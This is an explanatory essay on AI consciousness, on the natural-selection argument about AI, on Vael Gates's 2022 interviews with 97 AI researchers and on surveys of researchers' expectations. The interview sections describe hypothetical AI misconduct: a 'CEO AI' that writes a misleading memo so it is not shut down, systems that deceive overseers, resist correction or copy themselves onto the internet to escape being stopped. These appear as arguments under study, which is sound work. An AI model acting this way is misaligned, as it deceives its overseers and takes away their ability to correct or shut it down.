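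*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that people's reports of their experience are normally good evidence that they have it, but that a language model learns to imitate such reports in training and would probably produce them whether or not it was conscious. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) treats Lemoine's claim as part of a wider habit, among scholars as well as journalists, of describing language models in human terms. These points weaken the case for consciousness in LaMDA but don't show that LaMDA lacked it.

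### Chalmers's assessment

The dispute made Chalmers wonder what would count as evidence on either side. He gave his answer on 28 November 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He defined consciousness as subjective experience, so a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Most people believe this is true of a bat but not of a water bottle. Consciousness in this sense has little to do with being clever, since researchers widely agree that cats and mice are conscious.

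He thought the best evidence in favour was that language models could do so many different things. Twenty years earlier, people who saw such behaviour without knowing its cause would have taken it as fairly strong evidence of a mind. Against this, he considered six things that consciousness might require and that models like GPT-3 seemed to lack:

- a biological body, if silicon cannot support experience at all
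- senses, and a body to act with
- a model of the world and of itself, beyond patterns in text
- recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through the system and do not only pass forward
- a global workspace, a central clearing-house that makes information available to the rest of the mind
- unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs of its own

Chalmers did not think any of these was certainly necessary, but suggested that it would be reasonable to give each at least a one-in-three chance. A system that lacked all six would then be conscious only if none was required. If the six were independent, the probability of that would be

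(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09

The requirements are not independent, which raises the figure, but there may be others nobody has thought of, which lowers it. He settled on somewhat under 10 percent for the models of 2022. He rightly warned against taking the numbers too seriously, because small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. If each requirement has a one-in-four chance of ruling a model out, the result is 18 percent, and if each has an even chance, it is under 2 percent.

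His answer for later systems was different. Researchers were already trying to build every item on the list except biology. He thought it reasonable to give more than a 50 percent chance that, within a decade, they would have systems with all of these features and the apparent sophistication of an animal. If such a system had at least an even chance of being conscious, the probability of a conscious system within a decade would be 25 percent or more.

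OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after the talk, as *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) notes. The survey compares recent language models to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experience. Because a zombie would talk just as a person does, better conversation could not settle whether a model has experience.

Chalmers's figures were close to other philosophers' views. In a survey of professional philosophers that he and David Bourget conducted in 2020 and published in 2023, about 3 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that existing AI systems were conscious, and 82 percent rejected or leaned against it. Asked about future systems, 39 percent leaned towards consciousness, 27 percent leaned against it and 29 percent were neutral. The philosophers answered before the debate about LaMDA, and few of them specialise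 in how such systems work. Even so, their answers suggest that many who dismissed consciousness in current machines did not rule it out in principle.

### Danger without consciousness

The later arguments support Russell's view that a machine need not be conscious to be dangerous. Carlsmith's three properties concern a system's abilities, its planning and its model of the world. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is about rules for choosing actions, and would hold even for a rule written on paper. A heat-seeking missile can hit the wrong plane without feeling anything. Consciousness is also not enough to make a machine dangerous, since a conscious machine with the abilities of a mouse would be no threat to humanity.

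One item on Chalmers's list matters to both questions. He described language models as chameleons that could take on many characters and often seemed to have no stable goals of their own. This counted against their being conscious, on some theories, and also against their being the persistent planners in Carlsmith's argument. But a developer could give a model more stable goals because customers might want an assistant that sticks to a task, and that would not settle whether the model was conscious.

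Consciousness matters more for how people ought to treat machines. If AI systems could suffer, training, confining or switching them off might wrong them, and these are among the main ways to control a dangerous system. Carlsmith thought that advanced systems might eventually have just claims to political rights, and that humanity had very little idea how to tell which systems deserved moral concern. What the machines experience could also affect how bad it would be for them to replace us, which is the question behind his sixth premise. He did not think humans had a deep right to rule whatever they built, but he wanted them to decide deliberately whether to share power while they still could.

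LaMDA would not have been digital life even if Lemoine had been right about its feelings. It produced text when someone prompted it, but it did not keep itself running or copy itself.

### Natural selection

In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI could acquire some of the dangerous traits of living things without anyone designing them in. He and two colleagues restated the argument that June in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

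Natural selection can act on any population whose members differ, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer copies depending on those traits, even if they have no cells or genes. AI systems could meet these conditions as companies try many versions, build on the ones that succeed and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expected this process to favour selfish traits, by which he meant those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not the AIs intend anything selfish. For example, a system that helps its makers develop more intelligent but less understandable successors reduces human control, even if everyone involved is pleased with its work. Over time, people might come to depend on a population of competing AIs that they could no longer remove.

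Hendrycks in effect replied to LeCun and Zador that machines were about to go through natural selection too. A trait can spread simply because the systems that have it get copied more, so his argument, unlike Carlsmith's, does not need any machine to understand power and plan to get it.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is that people do most of the copying. Selection by customers and companies is more like breeding farm animals than like natural selection, and breeders have made cattle docile. If buyers prefer obedient software, obedience should spread. His concern is better founded when buyers cannot see the trait that matters, or when a firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not. But in those cases competition among companies is largely to blame, and governments can regulate it.

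The argument would be strongest for software that copied itself without anyone's permission, since human preferences would then have much less influence over which versions survived. Software can be copied exactly and almost instantly, which Geoffrey Hinton stressed in 2023 as an advantage over biological minds. But people decided how many copies of Minerva and Gato to run, and could stop running them.

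## Ninety-seven interviews with researchers in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a cognitive scientist on a fellowship at Stanford, presented short versions of these arguments to 97 AI researchers, one at a time, and discussed their answers with them. The interviews recorded the researchers' reasons as well as their opinions. Gates interviewed each researcher only once, so the results show what they thought that winter but not how much their views had changed since the 2010s.

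### The sample and the questions

Ninety-two of the 97 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Gates picked them at random and sent an email that offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. Usually fewer than 5 percent replied, and Gates acknowledged that this favoured sociable people with time to spare and people who wanted the money. The other five came from recommendations and were mostly senior. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, says they had thought about alignment far more than the rest. Eighty-seven of the sample were men and 38 were PhD students, and the median age was about 30.

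The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. In a talk, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, Gates noted that the last interview was on 4 March, before Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato came out. Gates also noted that Russia had invaded Ukraine partway through the interviews, which may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

Gates first asked about general hopes and worries, then about what the world would look like in 50 years or more, which most of the researchers had never considered. Gates then described AGI as AI that might replace all current human jobs, with, for example, a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". After recalling the ten years from AlexNet to GPT-3, Gates said that more money, talent and computation might be enough to reach AGI, or that the field might hit a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked whether AGI would ever happen and, if so, when.

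Gates then presented two arguments, both using the example of the CEO AI. In the first, its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to translate these wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the claim that a very intelligent system will not pursue exactly the goal its designers had in mind, and that this is dangerous.

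Gates asked about the claim that a very intelligent system will have reason to stop people from switching it off or getting in the way of its goals, and that this too is dangerous. In the example, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out whatever might worry them.

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang read the interview transcripts and tagged common responses, with occasional corrections from Gates. Shermohammed and Gates then counted the tags in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023). Huang knew the project's purpose while tagging, and nobody systematically checked the tags, so small differences between the counts mean little.

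### Whether AGI would come

Seventy-three of the 97 researchers (75 percent) said at some point in their interviews that AGI would come. Some gave more than one date, so the percentages for the different dates add up to more than 100.

| When AGI would come | Share of the 73 (%) |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40 |
| In more than 200 years | 18 |
| Very uncertain, with a wide range | 28 |

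Another 21 people (22 percent) said only that AGI would never come. But nine of the 73 had also said "never". Shermohammed and Gates checked four of those nine and found that they gave a date after saying "never", which suggests that they changed their minds while talking to Gates. Without the nine, about two thirds of the sample expected AGI.

Even that figure is weak evidence of what researchers thought about deep learning, because Gates had allowed for a new paradigm. Someone who agreed with Marcus that deep learning was nearing a wall could still answer yes, and a number of researchers said that deep learning would not be enough. Most of the sample therefore believed in AGI by some route, which is a weaker belief than the capability claim.

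Those who answered "never" most often said they could not see current progress leading to AGI. Others thought that human biology or creativity was special, that intelligence needed a body, or that nobody could build AGI before understanding the brain. Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that human engineers are often more efficient than evolution. That is a good reply to the claim that AGI is impossible, but not a reason to expect AGI soon. Some researchers said that people would notice the danger and stop. Gates doubted that people would stop something with so much money and power behind it.

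Only two interviewees let Gates publish their transcripts under their names, and they had very different outlooks. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at Toronto, said expensive systems that could compete with professionals such as lawyers were most likely five to ten years away. He expected cheap ones five to ten years after that, though he thought the whole process could easily take another decade or two.

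The other was Michael Littman, who in 2015 had called predictions of machines turning on people unrealistic. According to jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, he thought machines would probably become as smart as people, but so far in the future that work on the long-term risk was not valuable. Someone with that view would count among the 75 percent. Littman was still reassuring people in 2025, saying in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* that people, not programs, are in charge.

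### Objections to the alignment argument

Fifty-five researchers accepted the alignment argument at some point, 40 did not, and two gave no answer. Fifty-eight called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 55 who accepted it also rejected it. Many accepted it because they had already seen systems optimise the wrong thing.

A common objection was that researchers would solve the problem as part of normal development. On this view, a company that wants to sell a CEO AI has to make it do what customers want, so alignment would improve along with everything else. Gates found this confusing and accepted that alignment might improve steadily, but doubted that the companies building these systems had enough incentive to get it completely right. Both positions could be correct if a product can satisfy its buyers and still be dangerous. The optimistic view has since persuaded some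 specialists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough.

Others said that engineers would test a system before releasing it, find the faults and add safeguards, as they do with most technology. Gates answered with the second argument, that if a system has reason to avoid being switched off, its makers may get only one chance, because it will resist correction once it is running. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that machines will resist, because it gives a researcher who expects ordinary bugs no new reason to distrust testing.

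A third group pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. People have always pursued conflicting goals, and society has survived, so a misaligned machine might be no worse than a misaligned person. Gates gave three differences. Most people have much less power than a very advanced AI would have. People also share a biology and much of their culture, so a machine's values could be far stranger than any human's. Finally, we get to design the machine. This last difference is a reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that the danger is greater.

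Duvenaud's interview suggests another reply: misaligned humans may be dangerous enough. He thought that governments and social movements could already permanently ruin civilisation, and he expected AI to make control easier for them. He compared humanity's prospects with those of monkeys, whose future now depends on a slightly smarter primate that doesn't quite share their interests.

Some researchers thought designers would not write objectives that caused such trouble, and others thought alignment did not have to be perfect. The second view is a serious objection to how Gates put the question. A system can fail to do *exactly* what its designers intended and still be harmless, as most software is, so the argument also needs a reason to think small errors would grow into large ones.

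### Objections to the argument about shutdown

In the June talk, Gates said that researchers had been much less willing to accept the argument about shutdown, partly because it implied real danger. The final count does not show this. The number who accepted the argument at some point was again 55, while 36 did not and six gave no answer. The tags record whether someone agreed but not how reluctantly, which may explain the discrepancy.

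The most common objection was the one LeCun had made to Russell, that nobody would design the system's objective that way. The next was that people, or other AI systems, would watch over it. Gates thought oversight was essential but worried that a machine that reasoned better than its overseers could deceive them. Some said that people could physically stop it. Gates replied that a system with human-level reasoning would anticipate this and might copy itself onto the internet first. A few suggested not telling the machine that it could be shut down. Gates expected it to work that out, since it would have to understand the world to be useful.

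All of these replies assume a system that understands its own situation well. Gates conceded that this did not happen in the systems of early 2022, which were not good enough at reasoning. The researchers were mostly picturing systems closer to the ones they knew. In one of the anonymous transcripts that Gates published, an interviewee argued that GPT-3 had learned from so many writers that it had no single personality and was far too incoherent to pursue a plan. Branwen replied in the comments that a short prompt could make it take on one character and that longer prompts could keep it in that character. They disagreed about the agency claim, which evidence from later systems could settle.

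Gates sympathized most with researchers who said that nobody can predict how a system will fail until it is nearly built. Someone who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning and could hardly have done useful work on its safety. Gates agreed that people should probably wait if AGI were 300 years away, but thought it might be 10, 20 or 40 years away. This argument, which depends entirely on when AGI arrives, was the closest the interviews came to answering Ng's remark about Mars.

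Seventeen people said misuse by humans worried them more than misalignment, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous than AGI. Researchers who accepted either of the two arguments usually expected AGI to arrive eventually, but many who expected AGI rejected the reasons for fearing it.

### Differences between fields

The analysis sorted researchers by the interests on their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Some belonged to more than one field.

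| Field | Researchers | Did not accept the alignment argument (%) | Did not accept the shutdown argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fairness, privacy and related areas | 17 | 18 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30 | 42 |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35 | 32 |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56 | 44 |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57 | 47 |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 58 | 45 |

Reinforcement-learning researchers may have been quicker to recognise the alignment problem because they train systems by reward, as OpenAI did with its boat-racing program. But the groups are small, and the results depend on how researchers are assigned to fields. When the analysis used the researchers' own descriptions of their work, the share of deep-learning researchers who rejected the alignment argument rose from 35 percent to 55 percent, though that group had only ten people.

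None of the researchers in natural language processing fell into the group that expected AGI within 50 years, under either set of labels, even though they knew language models best and those models had produced most of the surprising results since 2020. This fits Bowman's complaint that his field was understating its own progress, but it could also mean that they had learned the models' limits by working with them.

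Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. This correlation was among the strongest in the data, but the analysis tested many pairs of variables, some of which would look significant by chance.

### What researchers knew, and what they did afterwards

Seventy-six percent of the sample had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had not heard of alignment before, so the argument could persuade people with no connection to the circles where it was popular. It helped that they heard it from a friendly interviewer who believed it.

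Gates thought AGI was likely within our lifetimes, wanted far more research on its safety, and argued with researchers who disagreed. In notes published with the first transcripts, Gates compared the work to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors". The project later produced a website, which its makers hoped people would forward to technical researchers, according to the *AI Risk Discussions website*. Arguing helps an interviewer draw out people's reasons, but it also makes the interview a poor measure of what they thought beforehand.

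Gates also chose which questions to ask. When researchers seemed frustrated or had rejected the main arguments, Gates often did not ask whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer, 13 (about 24 percent) were interested. If everyone without an answer would have said no, 13 percent of the whole sample would have been interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific problem or some incentive. Those who declined said that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they were not at the forefront of the field, or that they would need to see examples in current systems. During the interview, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so.

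On 29 July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask about the interview's effects. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 percent) said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new at work.

The half of the sample who reported a change in their beliefs may not have become more worried, because the email had no question about the direction of the change. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45 percent) than the others (60 percent). Some of the others may have accepted it later, or may just have found the conversation interesting. PaLM, Gato and Minerva had appeared in the meantime, and researchers may have found it hard to separate the effect of the interview from that of the news.

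Twelve people reported doing something new in their work, but none of them were among the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research. All 12 had either said no to such research or had no recorded answer. Stated interest was evidently a poor guide to what a researcher would do next, at least over five months. Gates later tried to predict from researchers' backgrounds which conversations would have lasting effects, but in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* called the process messy and gave up on publishing the workings.

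### Which arguments researchers wanted to read

In late 2022 Gates and Collin Burns tested whether the presentation of the case for danger affected how researchers received it. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they had about 28 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences read or watch eight introductions to the subject. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

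Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts about how larger systems can behave in new ways, ranked first. Gates's own talk and an essay by Bowman followed, then pieces by Russell and by John Schulman of OpenAI. Cotra's account of why alignment could be hard ranked second to last and a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last, though many people who already worried about AI admired their work. The researchers complained of philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and arguments from people who built AI.

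Commenters on the study suggested a simpler explanation, that researchers preferred the readings that said least about catastrophe. Steinhardt's posts barely argue that AI is an existential risk, so a sceptic can easily agree with them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gates's talk discussed human extinction at length and still did well. The talk also reported what other machine-learning researchers thought, which may have made the subject seem more respectable. Participants may also have favoured the talk because they knew that Gates was running the study and they had not yet been paid. Gates thought that this made little difference, since they criticised the readings freely.

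The ranking is also less exact than it looks. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, with the authors' names attached, so an early piece could affect how readers received a later one, and a famous name could help. For how much readers liked each piece, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce in so small a group. Readers also weren't asked whether any of the pieces had changed their minds about the danger.

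## The surveys of 2022 set against those of 2016 and 2019

Surveys asking similar groups of researchers the same questions in different years can show how opinion changed, which Gates's interviews cannot. AI Impacts ran such surveys in 2016 and 2022, and a team that included some of the same people ran a related survey in 2019. A separate 2022 survey covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP).

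### Who took part

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey. The team emailed everyone who had published at ICML or NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2015. Those who accepted were paid to answer a random selection of the questions, which took about 12 minutes. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions and put them to a random selection of researchers who had published at those conferences in 2021.

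In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 conferences and respondents to the 2016 survey, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked about much the same topics as the 2016 survey but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of the machines that respondents had to imagine.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the NLP Community Metasurvey. Bowman, one of the team, had complained the year before that his field was understating its own progress. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements. They also estimated what share of active NLP researchers would agree, which made it a metasurvey.

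| Survey | Dates | People in the target group | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | May to June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Mostly September to October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, and those who answered in 2016 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | May to June 2022 | Authors of at least two papers at the main NLP venues in three years | 327 of 6,323 (5%) |
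| AI Impacts, 2022 | June to August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) |

All respondents to the two 2022 surveys answered after PaLM and Gato were announced, and some answered after Minerva was. None of them had used ChatGPT yet, unlike the respondents to a larger AI Impacts survey in 2023.

### What moved between 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

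To measure expectations of harm, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) later counted how many people put at least half their probability on the worst answer.

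| Measure | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2059 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | 9% | 14% |
| Respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least 50% | 3% | 9% |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% |
| Good or extremely good outcome, mean probability | 57% | 50% |
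| Respondents wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |
| Respondents wanting it to have much more priority | 14% | 33% |
| Respondents giving an "intelligence explosion" argument at least an even chance of being right | 51% | 54% |

Opinion hardly changed on the argument in the last row, which is that once AI systems do nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

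The forecast date of HLMI also changed little. To produce it, AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. That year was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. AI Impacts described the wait as about eight years shorter, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself moved only two years earlier, although researchers had seen GPT-3, PaLM and Gato in the meantime.

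One explanation is that progress had been no faster than researchers expected. The 2016 respondents had also forecast 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. According to Zhang and colleagues, those forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were, in poker and Atari games. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that progress had outpaced researchers' forecasts by then, before Minerva appeared.

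Another explanation is that researchers do not base their forecasts for HLMI on their forecasts for particular abilities. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that the expected dates for 13 of 18 milestones had become earlier since 2016. The date for a machine-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition became 29 years earlier. But the date for HLMI moved from 2058 to 2060. (Their 2016 date is not 2061 because they combined the answers by a different method.) They also found no significant correlation between people's forecasts for the milestones and their forecasts for HLMI. Researchers could therefore be impressed by language models and still give the same distant date for HLMI.

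### How a mean can rise while the median stands still

The median is the answer of the person in the middle when everyone lines up in order, and the mean is the total of the answers divided by the number of people. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities, in percent, for an extremely bad outcome:

First survey: 0, 0, 1, 3, **5**, 10, 12, 20, 30

Second survey: 0, 0, 1, 3, **5**, 10, 17, 30, 60

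Only the answers from the three most worried respondents differ between the two surveys. The fifth answer is 5 in both, so the median is the same. The total rises from 81 to 126, so the mean rises from 9 to 14.

Something similar happened between 2016 and 2022, though the real surveys sampled different people each time. The share of respondents who answered at least 50 percent rose by six points. If those extra people would otherwise have answered 5 percent, they raised the mean by at least 0.06 × 45 = 2.7 points, more than half of its increase, and the rest came from smaller changes.

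The steady median is also less reassuring than it looks, because 48 percent of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if three more in every hundred had written 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled. Grace (2022) noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* how close the median respondent was to the group answering 10 percent or more. A quarter of respondents, however, put the chance at zero.

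People often misquote the median. The researcher in the middle saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is very different from 5 percent of researchers expecting one. That probability also assumes that HLMI arrives. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 60 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 5 percent chance of ending extremely badly if it does, should put the chance of both at 3 percent.

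Grace also wanted to know whether respondents had counted many lesser disasters as "extremely bad". In 2022 she added two questions that mentioned only human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and gave each to a different subset of respondents. The median probability that advances in AI would cause this was 5 percent, and the median probability that people's failure to control advanced AI would cause it was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Grace thought the discrepancy might be due to the different subsets, and the similar numbers suggested to her that the original question had captured fears of extinction-level disaster. The mismatch is a good reason not to read much into a difference between 5 and 10 percent in any of these results.

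### What the 2019 survey adds

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent in 2019, compared with 5 percent in 2016 and 2022. But most of the 2019 respondents were asked about a less capable kind of AI. Zhang and colleagues asked them about "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines collectively doing more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 and 2022 surveys asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers could reasonably think the 2019 version less dangerous, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that they were less worried that year.

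The change of definition may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues used the older, more demanding definition for people who had also answered in 2016, and found no significant difference between that group's overall outlook and everyone else's. But the group was small, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

The whole range of answers is more informative than the figure for the worst one. Zhang and colleagues scored the five outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and averaged them by probability:

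score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(good) − P(bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applying the formula to the mean probabilities for 2022 gives 2 × 0.24 + 0.26 − 0.17 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.29. Researchers were still optimistic on balance, but only about half as much as before. If the change of definition made little difference, nearly all of that fall came after autumn 2019, when GPT-3 and its successors were released.

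Support for safety research seems to have risen earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports other answers from the same 2019 survey. In it, 68 percent of respondents already wanted AI safety to have more priority, almost the same as the 69 percent in 2022, and this was before GPT-3 existed. But the wording had changed here too. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts described safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and its examples included long-term existential risks. The 2019 survey described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which few engineers would oppose. The 2016 and 2022 figures, 49 and 69 percent, can be fairly compared because the definition was the same, but the surveys can't show how much of that rise had happened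 by 2019.

Researchers didn't have to believe in catastrophe to want more safety research, either. AI Impacts' examples of such research also included making algorithms easier for people to interpret and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who shared Bender and Gebru's concerns about present harms and thought talk of extinction absurd could have asked for much more of both.

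### What NLP researchers believed, and what they thought their colleagues believed

The Metasurvey shows opinion at one moment, since nobody had asked NLP researchers these questions before. Its advantage is that it asked about current methods, whereas the definition of HLMI does not specify a method. Michael and colleagues found that 57 percent agreed that recent developments in large-scale machine learning, such as language models, were "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Respondents used their own definitions of AGI, so those who agreed may have had quite different machines in mind.

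Only 17 percent agreed with the much stronger claim that existing techniques, given the computation and data that could come to exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. This claim is close to Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, though limited to language. At least 40 percent of those who took a side must therefore have thought that large models were a real advance towards AGI without thinking that scaling up existing techniques would be enough.

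Respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 percent of their colleagues would accept the statement about scaling. The gap of 30 points between that guess and the true figure was the largest in the survey. Part of the gap may have arisen because respondents chose from five bands, and someone with no idea would naturally pick the middle one, 40 to 60 percent. This moves the average guess towards 50 percent whatever the true figure is. For example, 82 percent wanted NLP to make more use of fields such as cognitive science, but the average guess was 53 percent.

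Uncertainty can't explain all of the mistakes. Half of the respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and about half said the same of other assumptions that experts build into a system. Guesses drawn to the middle would have been right in both cases, but the respondents' guesses were well below half. So NLP researchers did think that their field had moved further towards scaling than it had. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models, which many of their respondents followed on Twitter, did not reflect the views of the whole community.

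An older survey also suggested that researchers misjudge one another. In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. More than half answered "not much", although their forecasts varied enormously. So even an insider's impression that "everyone" in the field had come to expect AGI, or that hardly anyone worried about it, is poor evidence of what the field believed.

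Respondents guessed each other's views on language understanding much more accurately. Fifty-one percent agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and the average guess was 49 percent. Agreement rose to 67 percent for models that also learned from images or from acting in the world, a distinction Bender and Koller had drawn in 2020. The statement was about what some future model could do, so the even split doesn't show that half the field thought GPT-3 understood anything.

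Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Dislike of the technology does not fully explain this, since 87 percent expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world, and about a third of those optimists also thought a catastrophe plausible. Respondents could have read "plausibly" differently, some as a chance of one in three and others as merely "not impossible". Some said they would have agreed if the statement had described something milder than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people choose the data, the design and the use. They may have disagreed with the statement for that reason, however dangerous they thought the technology was.

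### The people who did not answer

About five out of six researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the worry. Nine percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50 percent. In the most extreme case, where none of the researchers who did not reply would have done so, the share among everyone contacted would be about 1.5 percent.

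There are good reasons to think the bias was much smaller than this. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitations and usually offered money, which reached $50 in the last round of 2022. The opening screen in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* describes only a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". People saw the question about extinction after they had started, and AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* reports that three quarters of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey reached it.

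Grace and colleagues also looked up the careers of about 400 people who had answered in 2016 and 400 who had not. The two groups came from similar regions. Those who answered had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when someone expected HLMI, so non-response is less likely to have seriously distorted the dates. Grace and colleagues could not tell from people's websites whether those who had not answered were less worried.

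The Metasurvey was more exposed to this problem. Its organisers advertised it on Twitter, on mailing lists and with free stickers at a conference, and people chose to take part knowing roughly what it was about. Americans made up 58 percent of the respondents but 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, while researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members. A more representative sample might not have split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language, because 61 percent of respondents in the United States thought it could, compared with 31 percent of those in Europe.

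A bias that was the same in both AI Impacts surveys would affect the percentages in each but not the difference between them. The changes are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, unless the kind of person who responded also changed.

### How the wording changed the answers

A framing effect is a difference in answers that comes from how someone asks the question. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some people in how many years HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and their median answer was 40. It asked others how likely HLMI was within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 percent, though 50 percent would have matched the first group. Grace found the same effect in 2022. People who gave years produced a combined forecast of 29 years, and people who gave probabilities produced one of 46. The resulting dates, 2051 and 2068, are 17 years apart, so the move from 2061 to 2059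 is negligible by comparison.

A different change of wording had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked a subset of the 2016 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task could do every job, so this should come no later than HLMI. Respondents put it 122 years away, compared with 45 for HLMI. They had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made them more aware of the difficulties. The forecast of 2059 leaves out the 2022 answers about occupations, and AI Impacts warned that this probably made the date too early.

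These results suggest that most researchers did not have a settled date in mind and produced one when asked. The same may be true of their estimates of disaster. In her account of the 2016 results, Grace allowed that the 5 percent might be a "misuse of small probabilities". Few people have practice telling a 5 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance, and people given a form with five boxes may feel they should put something in each.

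### Whether individuals changed their minds

The field had grown so much that even a perfect pair of surveys could not show that anyone had changed their mind. In 2016 the whole target group was 1,634 people. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted more than two and a half times as many, and they were only some of the researchers who had published at the 2021 conferences. Many of them must have entered the field after 2016, and newcomers who were already worried could have raised the average level of concern without any longer-standing researcher changing their mind.

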